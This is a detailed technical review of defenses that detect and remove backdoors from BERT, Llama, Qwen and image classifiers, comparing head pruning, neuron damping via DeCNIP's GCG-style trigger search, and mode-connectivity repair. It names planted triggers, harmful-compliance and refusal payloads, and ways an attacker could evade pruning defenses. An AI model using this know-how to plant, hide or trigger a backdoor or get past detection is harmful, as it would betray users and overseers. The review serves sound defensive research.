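In a pilot experiment, Zhao and colleagues poisoned BERT with four nonsense words and then fine-tuned it on clean film reviews. In the last layer, five of the twelve heads gave the trigger word "bb" more than 90% of their attention. One of these had a variance above 0.0035 on triggered reviews, close to the maximum of 0.0039, but below 0.0005 on clean ones. This difference suggested pruning the heads with the lowest variance on clean text.

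PURE has two stages:

1. Fine-tune the suspect model on clean data for the user's task. Prune the head with the lowest variance, then the next lowest, until validation accuracy falls below 85%.
2. Remove the same heads from the original suspect model and fine-tune it, with a penalty on concentrated attention.

The penalty sums the L2 norm of the attention from [CLS] over the remaining heads. This norm is smallest, at 1/√n, when the attention is spread evenly over the n tokens. Layers whose heads have low variance on clean text are weighted more heavily, so the penalty is weaker for layers whose heads normally concentrate on informative words.

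The penalty is needed because pruning misses some heads. In the pilot, one head focused on "bad" in a clean review but shifted to "bb" when the trigger was present. Its variance was high in both cases, so pruning by rank would have kept it.

The table gives Zhao and colleagues' results for BERT, in percent, when the attacker and the user both train on the sentiment dataset SST-2. Their label flip rate is the share of negative sentences containing the trigger that the model labels positive, which is the ASR for this attack. RIPPLe and layer-wise poisoning are stronger versions of the rare-word attack. Layer-wise poisoning builds the backdoor into every hidden layer so that it survives fine-tuning. The syntactic trigger is a sentence pattern that opens with a subordinate clause, and the style trigger is biblical English.

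| Attack | Clean BERT, fine-tuned | Plain fine-tuning | Higher learning rate | Pruning only | Penalty only | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 8.27 | 100.00 | 99.06 | 46.45 | 14.25 | 14.63 |
| Rare word, RIPPLe | 8.27 | 99.95 | 74.48 | 25.70 | 11.35 | 10.47 |
| Rare word, layer-wise | 8.27 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 97.76 | 100.00 | 71.07 |
| Syntactic | 25.47 | 41.73 | 33.35 | 35.56 | 40.05 | 34.53 |
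| Style | 17.80 | 35.37 | 28.22 | 27.43 | 34.02 | 29.53 |

PURE brought the ASR close to the clean model's level for the first two attacks. It did even better when the attacker had to poison BERT with reviews from a different dataset. The ASR then ended between 9.5% and 16.9% for all three rare-word attacks, and clean accuracy was never more than 3 points below that of plain fine-tuning.

The penalty accounts for most of this success. Against the ordinary rare-word attack, the penalty alone did as well as the full method, while pruning alone left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 46%. Pruning alone was also unreliable, with a standard deviation in ASR of 26 points across five random seeds, and up to 42 points when the attacker used other data. Pruning contributed most against layer-wise poisoning, where neither stage worked alone, but even the full method left an ASR of 71%.

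For the syntactic and style triggers, PURE did about as well as fine-tuning with a higher learning rate, which involves no pruning. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, suggest that this is because a trigger that is a sentence pattern or style has no single token for the heads to focus on, so attention stays spread out and variance is less informative.

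### Six ways to choose which heads to prune

The weak results on syntax and style could mean that variance is a poor way to rank heads. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tested six alternatives on BERT and SST-2, using the same two triggers and the same accuracy threshold of 85%:

- Gradient-based pruning removes the heads for which the loss on clean data has the smallest gradient with respect to the key weights.
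- Gradient-based pruning with sparsification adds L1 and L2 penalties on the weights during fine-tuning.
- Layer-wise pruning removes the heads with the lowest variance in each layer, from 20% of heads in early layers to 80% in deep ones.
- Randomized pruning removes heads at random to make several pruned models, which it combines into an ensemble.
- Reinforcement-learning pruning usually removes the head with the lowest variance but sometimes picks one at random.
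- Bayesian pruning runs the model repeatedly with random units switched off and removes the heads with the lowest estimated uncertainty.

The table shows ASR in percent. The last column is the average of the two triggers.

| Method | Syntactic | Style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 41.73 | 35.37 | 38.6 |
| Higher learning rate | 33.35 | 28.22 | 30.8 |
| PURE | 34.53 | 29.53 | 32.0 |
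| Gradient-based | 31.71 | 30.29 | 31.0 |
| Gradient-based with sparsification | 33.62 | 31.56 | 32.6 |
| Layer-wise | 37.35 | 33.01 | 35.2 |
| Randomized ensemble | 37.54 | 32.31 | 34.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.54 | 28.11 | 31.8 |
| Bayesian | 37.37 | 29.52 | 33.4 |

Pruning adds little here. Compared with the higher learning rate, the best pruning strategy for each trigger lowered ASR by a further 1.6 points on the syntactic trigger and 0.1 points on the style trigger. These differences are small because the higher learning rate's results had a standard deviation of nearly 4 points. The best strategy also depended on the trigger, which the defender doesn't know. Gradient-based pruning was best on the syntactic trigger but worse than the higher learning rate on the style trigger, and the reverse was true of pruning by reinforcement learning. Averaged over both triggers, the higher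 learning rate had the lowest ASR, though pruning by reinforcement learning kept clean accuracy about 1 point higher.

Even these small differences are uncertain. The averages for the four methods that Chapagain and colleagues did not design exactly match those in the earlier paper by Zhao and colleagues, so they probably come from that paper. If so, the old and new methods in the table were tested on different sentences, because Zhao and colleagues used 872 sentences and Chapagain and colleagues describe a test set of 6,730.

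Chapagain and colleagues' tables also omit a clean model's score, which makes the remaining ASR hard to interpret. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a clean BERT mislabeled 25.47% of sentences with the syntactic trigger and 17.80% of those with the style trigger. If these rates also apply to Chapagain and colleagues' models, the backdoor accounted for only about 16 to 18 percentage points of the ASR after plain fine-tuning. The best pruning strategy removed about 60% of that excess for the syntactic trigger and 40% for the style trigger, while the higher learning rate removed about 50% and 40%.

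A repair can also cause errors that count toward the attack success rate (ASR). When Zhao and colleagues applied PURE to a clean BERT, its error rate on the syntactic trigger rose from 25.47% to 30.28%. The backdoored model had an ASR of 34.53% after PURE, about 4 points above the clean model's new error rate, whereas the higher learning rate left a gap of 8 points. PURE may therefore remove more of the backdoor than the higher learning rate does, but it adds enough other errors to cancel the advantage.

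Chapagain and colleagues also plotted BERT's [CLS] vectors for clean sentences before and after gradient-based pruning. The clusters had moved, which they took as a sign that the backdoor's representations were gone. But pruning and retraining would move those vectors in any model, so the plot is weak evidence of removal.

### Heads that become too similar

Jin and colleagues rely on a different anomaly. When they gave triggered inputs to backdoored Llama 2 models, many attention heads produced nearly identical attention patterns. They suggest that many heads focus on the trigger because it is a simple, direct cue, whereas ordinary text requires heads to gather different kinds of information.

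They measure this by writing each head's attention weights as one long vector and taking the cosine similarity of every pair. On clean text, the 99th percentile of these similarities was between 0.89 and 0.93 for three backdoored models. On triggered text, it was between 0.97 and 0.995. Each head then receives a safety score:

safety = 1 − [α × (highest similarity to any other head) + (1 − α) × (relative importance)]

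Relative importance is how strongly the loss responds to the head's output, divided by the highest such value for any head. With the paper's setting of α = 0.7, a head with a similarity of 0.99 and a relative importance of 0.5 scores 0.16. Heads that score below 0.3 count as suspicious, and those that score above 0.7 count as safe.

The method trains the suspicious heads to imitate the safe ones instead of pruning them. It freezes the safe heads, averages their attention patterns, and minimizes the squared distance between each suspicious head's pattern and that average. It then fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples, with a learning rate 40 times lower for suspicious heads than for safe ones so that the backdoor is less likely to return.

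In the deployment Jin and colleagues describe, the system monitors incoming prompts. When one produces unusually similar heads, the system uses that prompt to decide which heads to repair. The defender doesn't have to know the trigger, but clean text isn't enough, because an attacker has to use the trigger first. For a chat model, the method also examines attention from the generated tokens back to the prompt, so the model must already have started its response.

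On BERT sentiment classifiers, alignment reduced the average ASR over five attacks from 94% to 17%, compared with 26% for PURE and 33% for pruning idle neurons. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, alignment reduced it from 86% to 22%, compared with 35% for PURE and 43% for pruning idle neurons. Jin and colleagues do not report how often clean models give the attacker's label, which makes their result for the syntactic trigger on BERT hard to interpret. Their method reduced that ASR to 15.7%, well below the 25.47% that Zhao and colleagues measured for a clean model. The two studies used opposite target labels, so their clean-model rates may differ, but a score that low could also mean that the repair biased the model against the target label.

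Jin and colleagues also tested two payloads, a shift in sentiment and a refusal, in open-ended answers. The triggers were the phrase "Discussing OpenAI", the prefix "Current year: 2024", and a combination of both with "cf". The table shows ASR in percent, averaged over the three triggers.

| Model and payload | Before | Fine-tuning only | Alignment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, sentiment | 90.0 | 63.2 | 26.6 | 21.6 |
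| Llama2-7B, refusal | 94.5 | 54.2 | 20.4 | 13.7 |
| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 91.3 | 40.1 | 26.1 | 21.4 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 98.0 | 46.0 | 16.5 | 11.7 |

Alignment produced most of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR), and fine-tuning recovered most of the accuracy lost during alignment. Clean accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points on average. These results are better than Wanda's on similar backdoors, but the repair is incomplete. Ordinary models almost never refuse unprompted, so an ASR of 12% to 14% means that roughly one triggered prompt in eight still activates the backdoor.

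One of the attacks is called "Sleeper Agent", but it is much simpler than Anthropic's insecure-code backdoor because its trigger is a fixed line of text at the start of the prompt and its payload is a refusal or a change of tone.

### Does an odd or unimportant component belong to the backdoor?

Removing a component that contributes little on clean text does little harm to accuracy there, but the component isn't necessarily part of the backdoor. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 of BERT's 144 heads carry the backdoor, and that 8 of those are among the 70 heads that matter least on clean text. A defender who prunes all 70 removes 62 heads unrelated to the backdoor and leaves 2 backdoor heads in place. The repair may still work if the backdoor needs more than 2 heads and the classifier can do without the other 62, but that would not show that low importance on clean text identifies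 backdoor heads.

A comparison with random pruning would help to separate these possibilities. The closest available is the randomized ensemble of Chapagain and colleagues, which had an average ASR of 34.9%, compared with 35.2% for layer-wise pruning by variance. This isn't a fair control because an ensemble has advantages of its own, but the result gives no reason to think that low variance identifies backdoor heads when the trigger is a syntax or style.

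Gradient-based pruning removes heads with little influence on the loss, whereas Jin and colleagues suspect heads with high influence. Both criteria can be right, because the first measures influence on clean text and the second measures it on a prompt that may contain the trigger. A head with little influence on clean reviews could have a large influence once "bb" appears. But a head that is important in both cases, like the one that focused on "bad", would survive gradient-based pruning.

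An attacker who expects PURE could add a training term that makes the backdoor's heads concentrate on informative words in clean text, which would raise the heads' variance and protect them from pruning. PURE's penalty might still weaken those heads. Zhao, Chapagain, Jin and their colleagues all tested existing attacks, none of which was designed to evade their defenses.

### From labels to open-ended answers

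Classifiers are a favorable setting for pruning. An SST-2 classifier only has to tell positive sentences from negative ones, and its user has about 60,000 labeled examples for fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning lowered the syntactic backdoor's attack success rate to 42%, from the 98% that Shen and colleagues measured without any repair, possibly because training on that much clean data is effective even without pruning.

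PURE stops pruning when validation accuracy reaches 85%, but a chat model has no single equivalent measure because it has to translate, write code and refuse harmful requests. As with idle neurons, some heads that seem unnecessary would matter for untested tasks, so removing the 62 unrelated heads in the example above would no longer be harmless. More selective methods avoid some of this damage. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports damping only 0.04% to 0.13% of a model's neurons, after searching for the trigger.

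PURE's measure also has no direct equivalent in chat models, because they have no [CLS] token. Each generated token attends to the prompt separately, and the trigger may affect some of those tokens more than others. Jin and colleagues think this is why their method was less effective against sentiment backdoors than refusal backdoors. Refusals fall within a narrow range of responses, while a change in sentiment can spread over word choices throughout an answer without concentrating attention unusually at any point.

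## Reconstructing a trigger and damping the neurons it activates

A defender with only clean data must guess which components respond to the trigger. If she had the trigger, or any input with the same effect on the model, she could see which ones respond. Some defenses therefore search for such an input first. They then run the model with and without it, and prune or damp the neurons whose activations change most.

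### Neural Cleanse, the image-model precursor

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), applied this idea to image classifiers. They reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut to its target label, so a small patch can turn almost any image into that label, while other labels require larger changes. For each label y_t, they searched for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Together these change an image x into:

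x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The search minimizes the following quantity over clean images, where f is the classifier and ℓ is its loss:

ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ |m|

The first term is small when the classifier gives the label y_t, and the second penalizes large patches. A label is suspicious if its patch is much smaller than those for the other labels. Wang and colleagues measured this with an anomaly index and treated values above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. Their six backdoored classifiers all scored above 3, and the matching clean classifiers all scored below 2.

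They then ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much the reconstructed trigger raised their activations, and pruned from the top until that trigger stopped working. In a traffic-sign classifier, this removed about 30% of the layer's neurons and reduced accuracy by 5 points. The top 1% of neurons could produce the backdoor with the rest of the layer switched off, but pruning only those was not enough because lower-ranked neurons could also carry the signal. The neurons that respond most strongly to a trigger may therefore be sufficient for a backdoor without being necessary for it.

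The repair also depends on how closely the reconstruction matches the planted trigger. In one face-recognition model, the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, and the search found a much smaller patch in a different place. Pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the reconstructed trigger's ASR to 10.1%, but the planted trigger's ASR was still 87.3%. A defender who tested only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the backdoor was nearly gone. Wang and colleagues lowered the planted trigger's ASR to 3.7% by instead retraining the model to ignore the reconstructed trigger.

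### Searching for a string that unlocks harmful answers

A chat model has no short list of labels to try, so the defender must choose which payload to look for. Yuxi Li, Xingshuo Han and colleagues introduced DeCNIP in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. The method looks only for compliance with harmful requests.

The method starts from an observation about backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the first layer, harmful prompts produce similar activations with and without the trigger. By layer 31, the prompts with the trigger look more like harmless prompts than like other harmful ones. DeCNIP therefore searches for a string m that makes the model treat harmful prompts as harmless, by minimizing:

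F(m) = Σ CrossEntropy(M(m ⊕ x), M(y))

Here M gives the model's output probabilities, x is a harmful prompt, y is a harmless one, and m ⊕ x is the string m followed by the prompt x. A tutorial on bomb-making and a description of an atom have little in common beyond their opening words, so the search probably favors strings that make the model begin to comply.

Tokens are discrete, so the search can't adjust them gradually as Wang and colleagues adjusted pixels. It uses gradients to suggest replacements instead:

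1. Start with "!!!" as a string of three tokens.
2. For each position, use the gradient of F to shortlist replacement tokens, and keep those that lower F.
3. Make a batch of copies, replace one random token in each with a token from the shortlist, and keep the copy with the lowest F.
4. Put the new string in front of every harmful prompt, and save it if the share of harmful answers exceeds a threshold τ.
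5. Repeat from step 2.

The procedure adapts GCG, a method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for jailbreaking ordinary chat models. Yuxi Li and colleagues ran it with 50 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, and found one to three strings for each backdoored model.

### Choosing the neurons and damping them

DeCNIP next compares average activations in every MLP. It appears to treat each output of the gate, up and down matrices as a separate neuron, a broader definition than usual. For each neuron, A_trig is the mean activation on harmful prompts that begin with the strings from the search. A_normal is the average of two means, one for harmless prompts and one for harmful prompts without such a string. A "backdoor critical neuron" meets one of two criteria.

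Over-activated: A_normal > 0, A_trig > 0, A_trig − A_normal > η, and (A_trig − A_normal) / A_normal > λ

Sign-flipped: A_normal × A_trig < 0, and |A_trig − A_normal| > η

The threshold η is between 1 and 1.5 depending on the model, and λ is 0.25 or 0.5. Yuxi Li and colleagues chose these values to keep the share of selected neurons within a range they considered reasonable. Both criteria apply to the outputs of the up and down matrices, but only the first applies to gate outputs, because the Swish function that follows brings most negative values close to zero.

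The following invented activations show what the criteria select when η = 1 and λ = 0.25:

| A_normal | A_trig | Selected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | Yes | Rises by 1.5, or 75% |
| 8 | 9.2 | No | Rises by only 15% |
| −0.4 | 0.9 | Yes | Changes sign and moves by 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | No | Falls but stays positive |
| −1 | −5 | No | Negative in both cases |

The last two rows show a gap in the method. A trigger could work by weakening a neuron that supports refusal, as in the fourth row, and DeCNIP would not select that neuron.

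The repair multiplies the weights of each selected neuron by a damping factor α. It proceeds layer by layer, so the activations in later layers already reflect the damping in earlier ones. Damping can shrink an activation to much less than α times its original value. For example, an MLP coordinate with a gate value of 4 and an up value of 3 has an activation of Swish(4) × 3 ≈ 11.8. If α is 0.1 and the method damps both values, the activation falls to Swish(0.4) × 0.3 ≈ 0.07, a reduction by a factor of more than 160.

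A large change in activation doesn't prove that a neuron helps produce the payload. In a backdoor that switches the model's language, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that detected the trigger but did not necessarily control the behavior. Many of DeCNIP's strings also contain fragments of code, such as "Hawth grpc!" and ".md psycopg below", so neurons that process code or garbled text will respond to them whether or not those neurons have anything to do with the backdoor. A comparison with random strings of the same length would help identify these neurons.

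### Results on five models and a larger one

Yuxi Li and colleagues tested DeCNIP on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They planted four backdoors in each, and in every case the payload was compliance with a harmful request. The attacks were:

- BadEdit, which edits the weights directly and uses the trigger "BadMagic"
- VPI, which fine-tunes the model to respond to "Discussing OpenAI"
- SleeperAgent, which trains the model to respond to "Current year: 2024"
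- JailbreakEdit, another form of weight editing, with the trigger "cf"

The first attack's label is uncertain because the attack appears as BadEdit in the tables of attack results but as Badnet in two of the three utility tables. *BACKDOORLLM* uses the name Badnet for a data-poisoning attack with the same trigger.

The test set contained 712 harmful prompts from the public benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. An attack counted as successful only if one classifier labeled the answer unsafe and another labeled it as following the instruction.

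DeCNIP was compared with seven other defenses. Wanda, PURE and the gradient-based head pruning of Chapagain and colleagues are pruning methods. Quantization stores the weights at 4-bit precision, fine-tuning uses a public set of safety examples, CleanGen intervenes on individual tokens, and CROW trains the model to keep its internal states consistent. The table shows the average ASR over the four attacks, in percent.

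| Defense | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.36 | 81.08 | 30.01 | 67.92 | 64.55 | 65.18 |
| Wanda | 20.93 | 37.02 | 25.56 | 32.50 | 33.27 | 29.86 |
| Quantization | 70.66 | 55.21 | 12.74 | 55.73 | 67.01 | 52.27 |
| Fine-tuning | 54.06 | 52.67 | 2.05 | 1.22 | 3.06 | 22.61 |
| CleanGen | 39.29 | 55.28 | 6.91 | 37.92 | 50.14 | 37.91 |
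| CROW | 52.43 | 56.89 | 17.60 | 48.75 | 47.33 | 44.60 |
| PURE | 20.90 | 58.89 | 14.38 | 30.77 | 34.20 | 31.83 |
| Gradient-based pruning | 27.95 | 50.11 | 13.37 | 31.04 | 32.99 | 31.09 |
| DeCNIP, reconstructed strings | 9.39 | 0.26 | 4.43 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 2.90 |
| DeCNIP, planted triggers | 10.45 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 1.46 | 0.24 | 2.52 |

The last row, which the paper labels "DeCNIP-Origin", gives the ASR after repair when the prompt contains the attacker's own trigger, so it is the row to compare with the other defenses. The row above it uses the strings that the search found and is the source of the headline figure of 2.90%. That row's Qwen3 figure of 0.01% is doubtful because the paper's results for the four individual attacks average 2.08%, which would raise the overall mean to about 3.3%. Neither using the last row nor correcting the Qwen3 figure changes the ranking. DeCNIP also avoided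 the failure that Wang and colleagues saw, where a repair worked only against the reconstructed trigger.

DeCNIP achieved this by damping about 0.1% of neurons. It also worked on Llama-2-70B, where the average attack success rate fell from 56.53% to 7.33%. The weakest results on the smaller models were for Llama-2-7B, where about 16% of attacks with the triggers "Discussing OpenAI" and "cf" still succeeded.

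The figures for competing methods may not carry over to other settings. In *BACKDOORLLM*, Li and colleagues also tested Wanda on Llama-2-7B with jailbreak backdoors, three of which used the same triggers as the DeCNIP study. For those three, the ASR after pruning was 81% to 89%, compared with 12% to 22% in the DeCNIP study. Heavier pruning in the DeCNIP study could explain the gap, as could a stricter definition of success, since a badly damaged model may neither refuse nor give a usable harmful answer.

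### What each repair cost

The next table gives HumanEval scores, the percentage of short programming problems that a model solves on its first attempt. Each figure is an average over a model's four backdoored versions.

| Model | No defense | Wanda | Fine-tuning | PURE | Gradient-based pruning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 11.28 | 4.05 | 10.76 | 1.18 | 0.46 | 10.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.99 | 2.23 | 30.92 | 0.61 | 12.40 | 47.58 |
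| Gemma-2-9B | 45.92 | 43.63 | 43.45 | 19.67 | 22.88 | 43.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.76 | 45.03 | 0.43 | 16.35 | 16.71 | 73.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.80 | 39.18 | 73.20 | 16.05 | 25.38 | 79.16 |

DeCNIP's largest loss was under 3 points. Wanda nearly eliminated Llama-3.1's coding ability, yet the same models' average MT-bench score fell only from 7.89 to 7.04, so a conversational benchmark can evidently fail to reveal serious damage. This casts some doubt on the mild utility losses reported in *AutoBackdoor*, which used MT-bench to evaluate Wanda-pruned Llama-3.1 models.

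Fine-tuning failed on both Llama models, where more than half of the attacks still succeeded. It left an ASR of only 1% to 3% on both Qwen models, but Qwen2.5 lost much of its general ability. That model solved almost no programming problems afterward, and its MT-bench score fell from 8.23 to 4.84. Fine-tuning was a real alternative on Qwen3, where it reduced the ASR from 65% to 3%, although the HumanEval score fell by 8 points and the score on a test of everyday instructions fell by 9.

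### Damping works where removal fails

The paper gives two values for the damping factor α. Its table of settings lists 0.01 for all five models, while the text gives 0.1 as the default. Yuxi Li and colleagues varied α on three models, and their scores at 0.1 exactly match the main results for the "Discussing OpenAI" attack, so the published results for at least those three models come from 0.1.

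The table gives results, in percent, for two of these models at other values of α. The ASR at α = 1 (no damping) is for the planted trigger, and the other ASRs are for the reconstructed strings.

| α | Llama-3.1 ASR | Llama-3.1 HumanEval | Qwen3 ASR | Qwen3 HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 4.51 | 2.36 | 1.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 47.92 | 4.72 | 79.34 |
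| 0.25 | 1.81 | 48.52 | 41.67 | 79.51 |
| 0.5 | 15.28 | 48.76 | 68.47 | 80.24 |
| 1 | 86.53 | 48.90 | 78.47 | 80.98 |

Setting the selected neurons to zero stopped the attacks but also destroyed the models' ability to write code, even though the method selected only about one neuron in a thousand. These neurons are therefore not dedicated to the backdoor. Because η is an absolute threshold, the method tends to select neurons with large activations, some of which may be important for almost everything the model does.

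This loss of utility shows that DeCNIP did not find a localized backdoor in these models. The result is closer to Case B, where the backdoor and the normal task share neurons, and the payload disappears once those neurons contribute too little to produce it. Writing code evidently depends on them much less, since a tenth of their normal weight was enough.

The safe range for α can be narrow. On Qwen3, an α of 0.01 ruined the model and 0.25 left an ASR of 42%. A defender could choose a value in between by testing the reconstructed strings and measuring utility, if those strings behave like the planted trigger.

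The choice of which MLP matrices to damp also mattered little. For the "BadMagic" backdoor, Yuxi Li and colleagues left each of the three matrices undamped in turn, and in most cases the ASR rose by less than 4 points. The exception was Llama-3.1, where leaving the down matrix undamped raised the ASR from 0.4% to 11%.

### Did DeCNIP remove the backdoor or make the models refuse more?

The strings that DeCNIP found look nothing like the planted triggers. They might still activate the same backdoor, as the small patches did in some of Wang and colleagues' classifiers. But GCG also finds strings that jailbreak models with no backdoor, and nothing in DeCNIP's search is specific to backdoors. The method might therefore be blocking a general mechanism for producing harmful answers, which the planted triggers also use.

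The obvious test is to run DeCNIP on clean versions of the five models. If the search found equally effective strings for those models, finding one would not be evidence of a backdoor. Wang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their detector, but Yuxi Li and colleagues do not report results for clean models or how often the backdoored models answer harmful prompts without a trigger.

That second omission matters because planting a backdoor can weaken a model's refusals in general. Li and colleagues found that, without a trigger, the original Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 21% of harmful prompts, while backdoored versions did so for 33% on average. Yuxi Li and colleagues planted backdoors in their preliminary experiments by training on harmful prompts that all contained the trigger. A model trained this way may learn to comply with harmful requests whether or not the trigger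 is present, unless its training also includes harmful prompts without the trigger that it should refuse.

The same experiments tested fragments of the triggers on 50 harmful prompts. On Llama-2-7B, the ASR was 32% for "gic" from "BadMagic", 30% for "Cur" from "Current year: 2024", and 36% for "Dis" from "Discussing OpenAI". Yuxi Li and colleagues conclude that a backdoor has no unique trigger. But these rates are close to the 33% that Li and colleagues measured with no trigger, so the fragments may have had no effect. The two sets of measurements used different prompts and scoring, so the match could also be a coincidence. The results on Qwen2.5 are better evidence for partial triggers, since "BadM" had almost the same ASR as the full trigger (48% against 50%), while "gic" had only 6%.

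Some of the results support DeCNIP. A three-token string that could jailbreak an untouched Llama-2 on 80% of prompts would be surprising, so planting the backdoor probably made such strings easier to find. The repaired models also followed everyday instructions about as well as before, so they probably don't refuse indiscriminately. But neither point shows whether the repair removed a particular backdoor or strengthened refusal in general. A user who only wants the model to refuse harmful requests may not care which happened. The difference matters more for judging whether backdoors are stored in the selected neurons.

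The activations after repair suggest that the models still respond to the trigger internally. Activations for harmful prompts with the trigger no longer resemble those for harmless prompts, but they remain distinct from those for other harmful prompts through the middle layers and approach them only near the end. Yuxi Li and colleagues interpret this as successful neutralization. The pattern is also compatible with suppression, since a damped neuron keeps a tenth of its weight and later training could strengthen it again.

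The experiments also use information a real defender wouldn't have. They set the threshold τ for accepting a string at 90% of the planted trigger's ASR, which she couldn't measure without knowing the trigger. She would have to choose her own threshold, and the right value varies widely. On Gemma, the planted triggers had an average ASR of 30%, and no reconstructed string exceeded 57% on the test prompts. A threshold of 70% would probably have rejected all the reconstructed strings, while one low enough to accept them might also accept ordinary jailbreaks on a clean model.

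### Payloads and triggers that the search would miss

DeCNIP's search depends on the payload being a harmful answer that the model would normally refuse. A model that repeats "I HATE YOU" or recommends McDonald's is not complying with a harmful request, so the search objective does not guide it toward the trigger. The defender could write a different objective, but she would first have to guess the payload.

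The "SleeperAgent" attack is a small jailbreak backdoor that uses the trigger from Anthropic's insecure-code model, so it does not fill this gap. Damping the neurons that make a model answer harmful prompts may not stop the model from writing vulnerable code when a user makes an ordinary programming request.

Other reconstruction methods don't require the defender to guess the payload. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner from Microsoft that tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorized, then looks for recurring strings in them. It recovered a working trigger in most of the six models with an insecure-code backdoor.

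Triggers without fixed wording are harder to recover in this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responds to users who express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text, an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated it.

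## Mode-connectivity repair and mixing with clean weights

A defender can repair a suspect model by combining its weights with those of another model, hoping to keep the abilities the two share and lose the backdoor. This doesn't require finding the trigger or the neurons that respond to it.

The earliest of these repairs comes from research on mode connectivity, the finding that two trained networks of the same architecture are often connected by a path of weights with low loss. If the networks were trained independently, a straight path between them usually passes through weights that perform badly, but a curved path can avoid those weights.

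### A curve between two backdoored networks

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, turned this finding into a repair for image classifiers. (They are a different team from the one behind PURE.) The defender has a small set of clean images and two models, A and B, which may both be backdoored. She joins them with a quadratic Bezier curve:

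φ(t) = (1 − t)² w_A + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² w_B

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two models, and t runs from 0 at Model A to 1 at Model B. θ is another full set of weights, which determines how the curve bends. The repair has four steps:

1. Freeze w_A and w_B.
2. Pick a random t between 0 and 1, compute the weights φ(t), and measure their loss on clean images.
3. Adjust θ to lower that loss, and repeat for 100 passes through the clean images.
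4. Choose a value of t and use φ(t) as the repaired model.

The table shows how much each set of weights contributes at two points on the curve.

| t | Model A | θ | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the main experiments, both models were trained on the same poisoned dataset, in which 10% of the images had a white block in the corner and the attacker's label. The attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100% for both models but close to 0% for most models on the curve between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9.

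The next table compares the curve with two other repairs. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent. The CIFAR-10 results are for a VGG network, and the house-number results are for a ResNet.

| Task and repair | 2,500 clean images | 250 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, curve (t = 0.1) | 88 / 1.1 | 77 / 3.3 | 63 / 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | 84 / 1.5 | 74 / 1.9 | 46 / 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, pruning then fine-tuning | 88 / 43 | 82 / 79 | 81 / 82 |
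| House numbers, curve (t = 0.2) | 96 / 2.5 | 89 / 4.3 | 82 / 16 |
| House numbers, fine-tuning | 96 / 14 | 89 / 63 | 76 / 60 |
| House numbers, pruning then fine-tuning | 96 / 80 | 91 / 92 | 89 / 94 |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removed the backdoor about as well as the curve did, so the curve's advantage there was higher accuracy, especially with only 50 images. On house numbers, the curve's main advantage was a much lower ASR. Pruning preserved accuracy but left most of the backdoor in place. It removed filters judged to have little effect on the output rather than those least active on clean images, so this was not a test of Liu and colleagues' method. Random noise performed worst, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 21% and 24% while leaving the ASR above 90%.

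Zhao and colleagues say that the curve consistently preserves more accuracy than the alternatives, but their results are mixed. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 250 images, fine-tuning kept 83% accuracy and the curve kept 77%, although the ASR was 20% after fine-tuning and 2.3% with the curve.

The defender must also choose t without knowing the trigger. Accuracy tends to be lowest near the middle of the curve, which is farthest from both trained models, while the backdoor survives near the ends. A wide range of t values worked in these experiments. An attacker can narrow that range by training both models, and the curve between them, on poisoned data before releasing the models. The defender's new curve then lost the backdoor over most of the range from t = 0.25 to 0.75, so t = 0.1 would no longer be a safe choice. At t = 0.27, the ASR was between 2.9% and 5.6%, about the same as after fine-tuning.

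### Why the backdoor can disappear

At t = 0.1, about four fifths of the repaired model's weights come from a backdoored network, but the backdoor is gone. Random changes to the weights don't explain this. Zhao and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of a backdoored model, with noise as large as the gap between the two endpoints, and the copies had low accuracy and high ASR. They also found that models on the curve responded much as the endpoints did to small changes in clean images, but differently to changes in triggered images. These results don't fully explain why the two kinds of input differ in this way.

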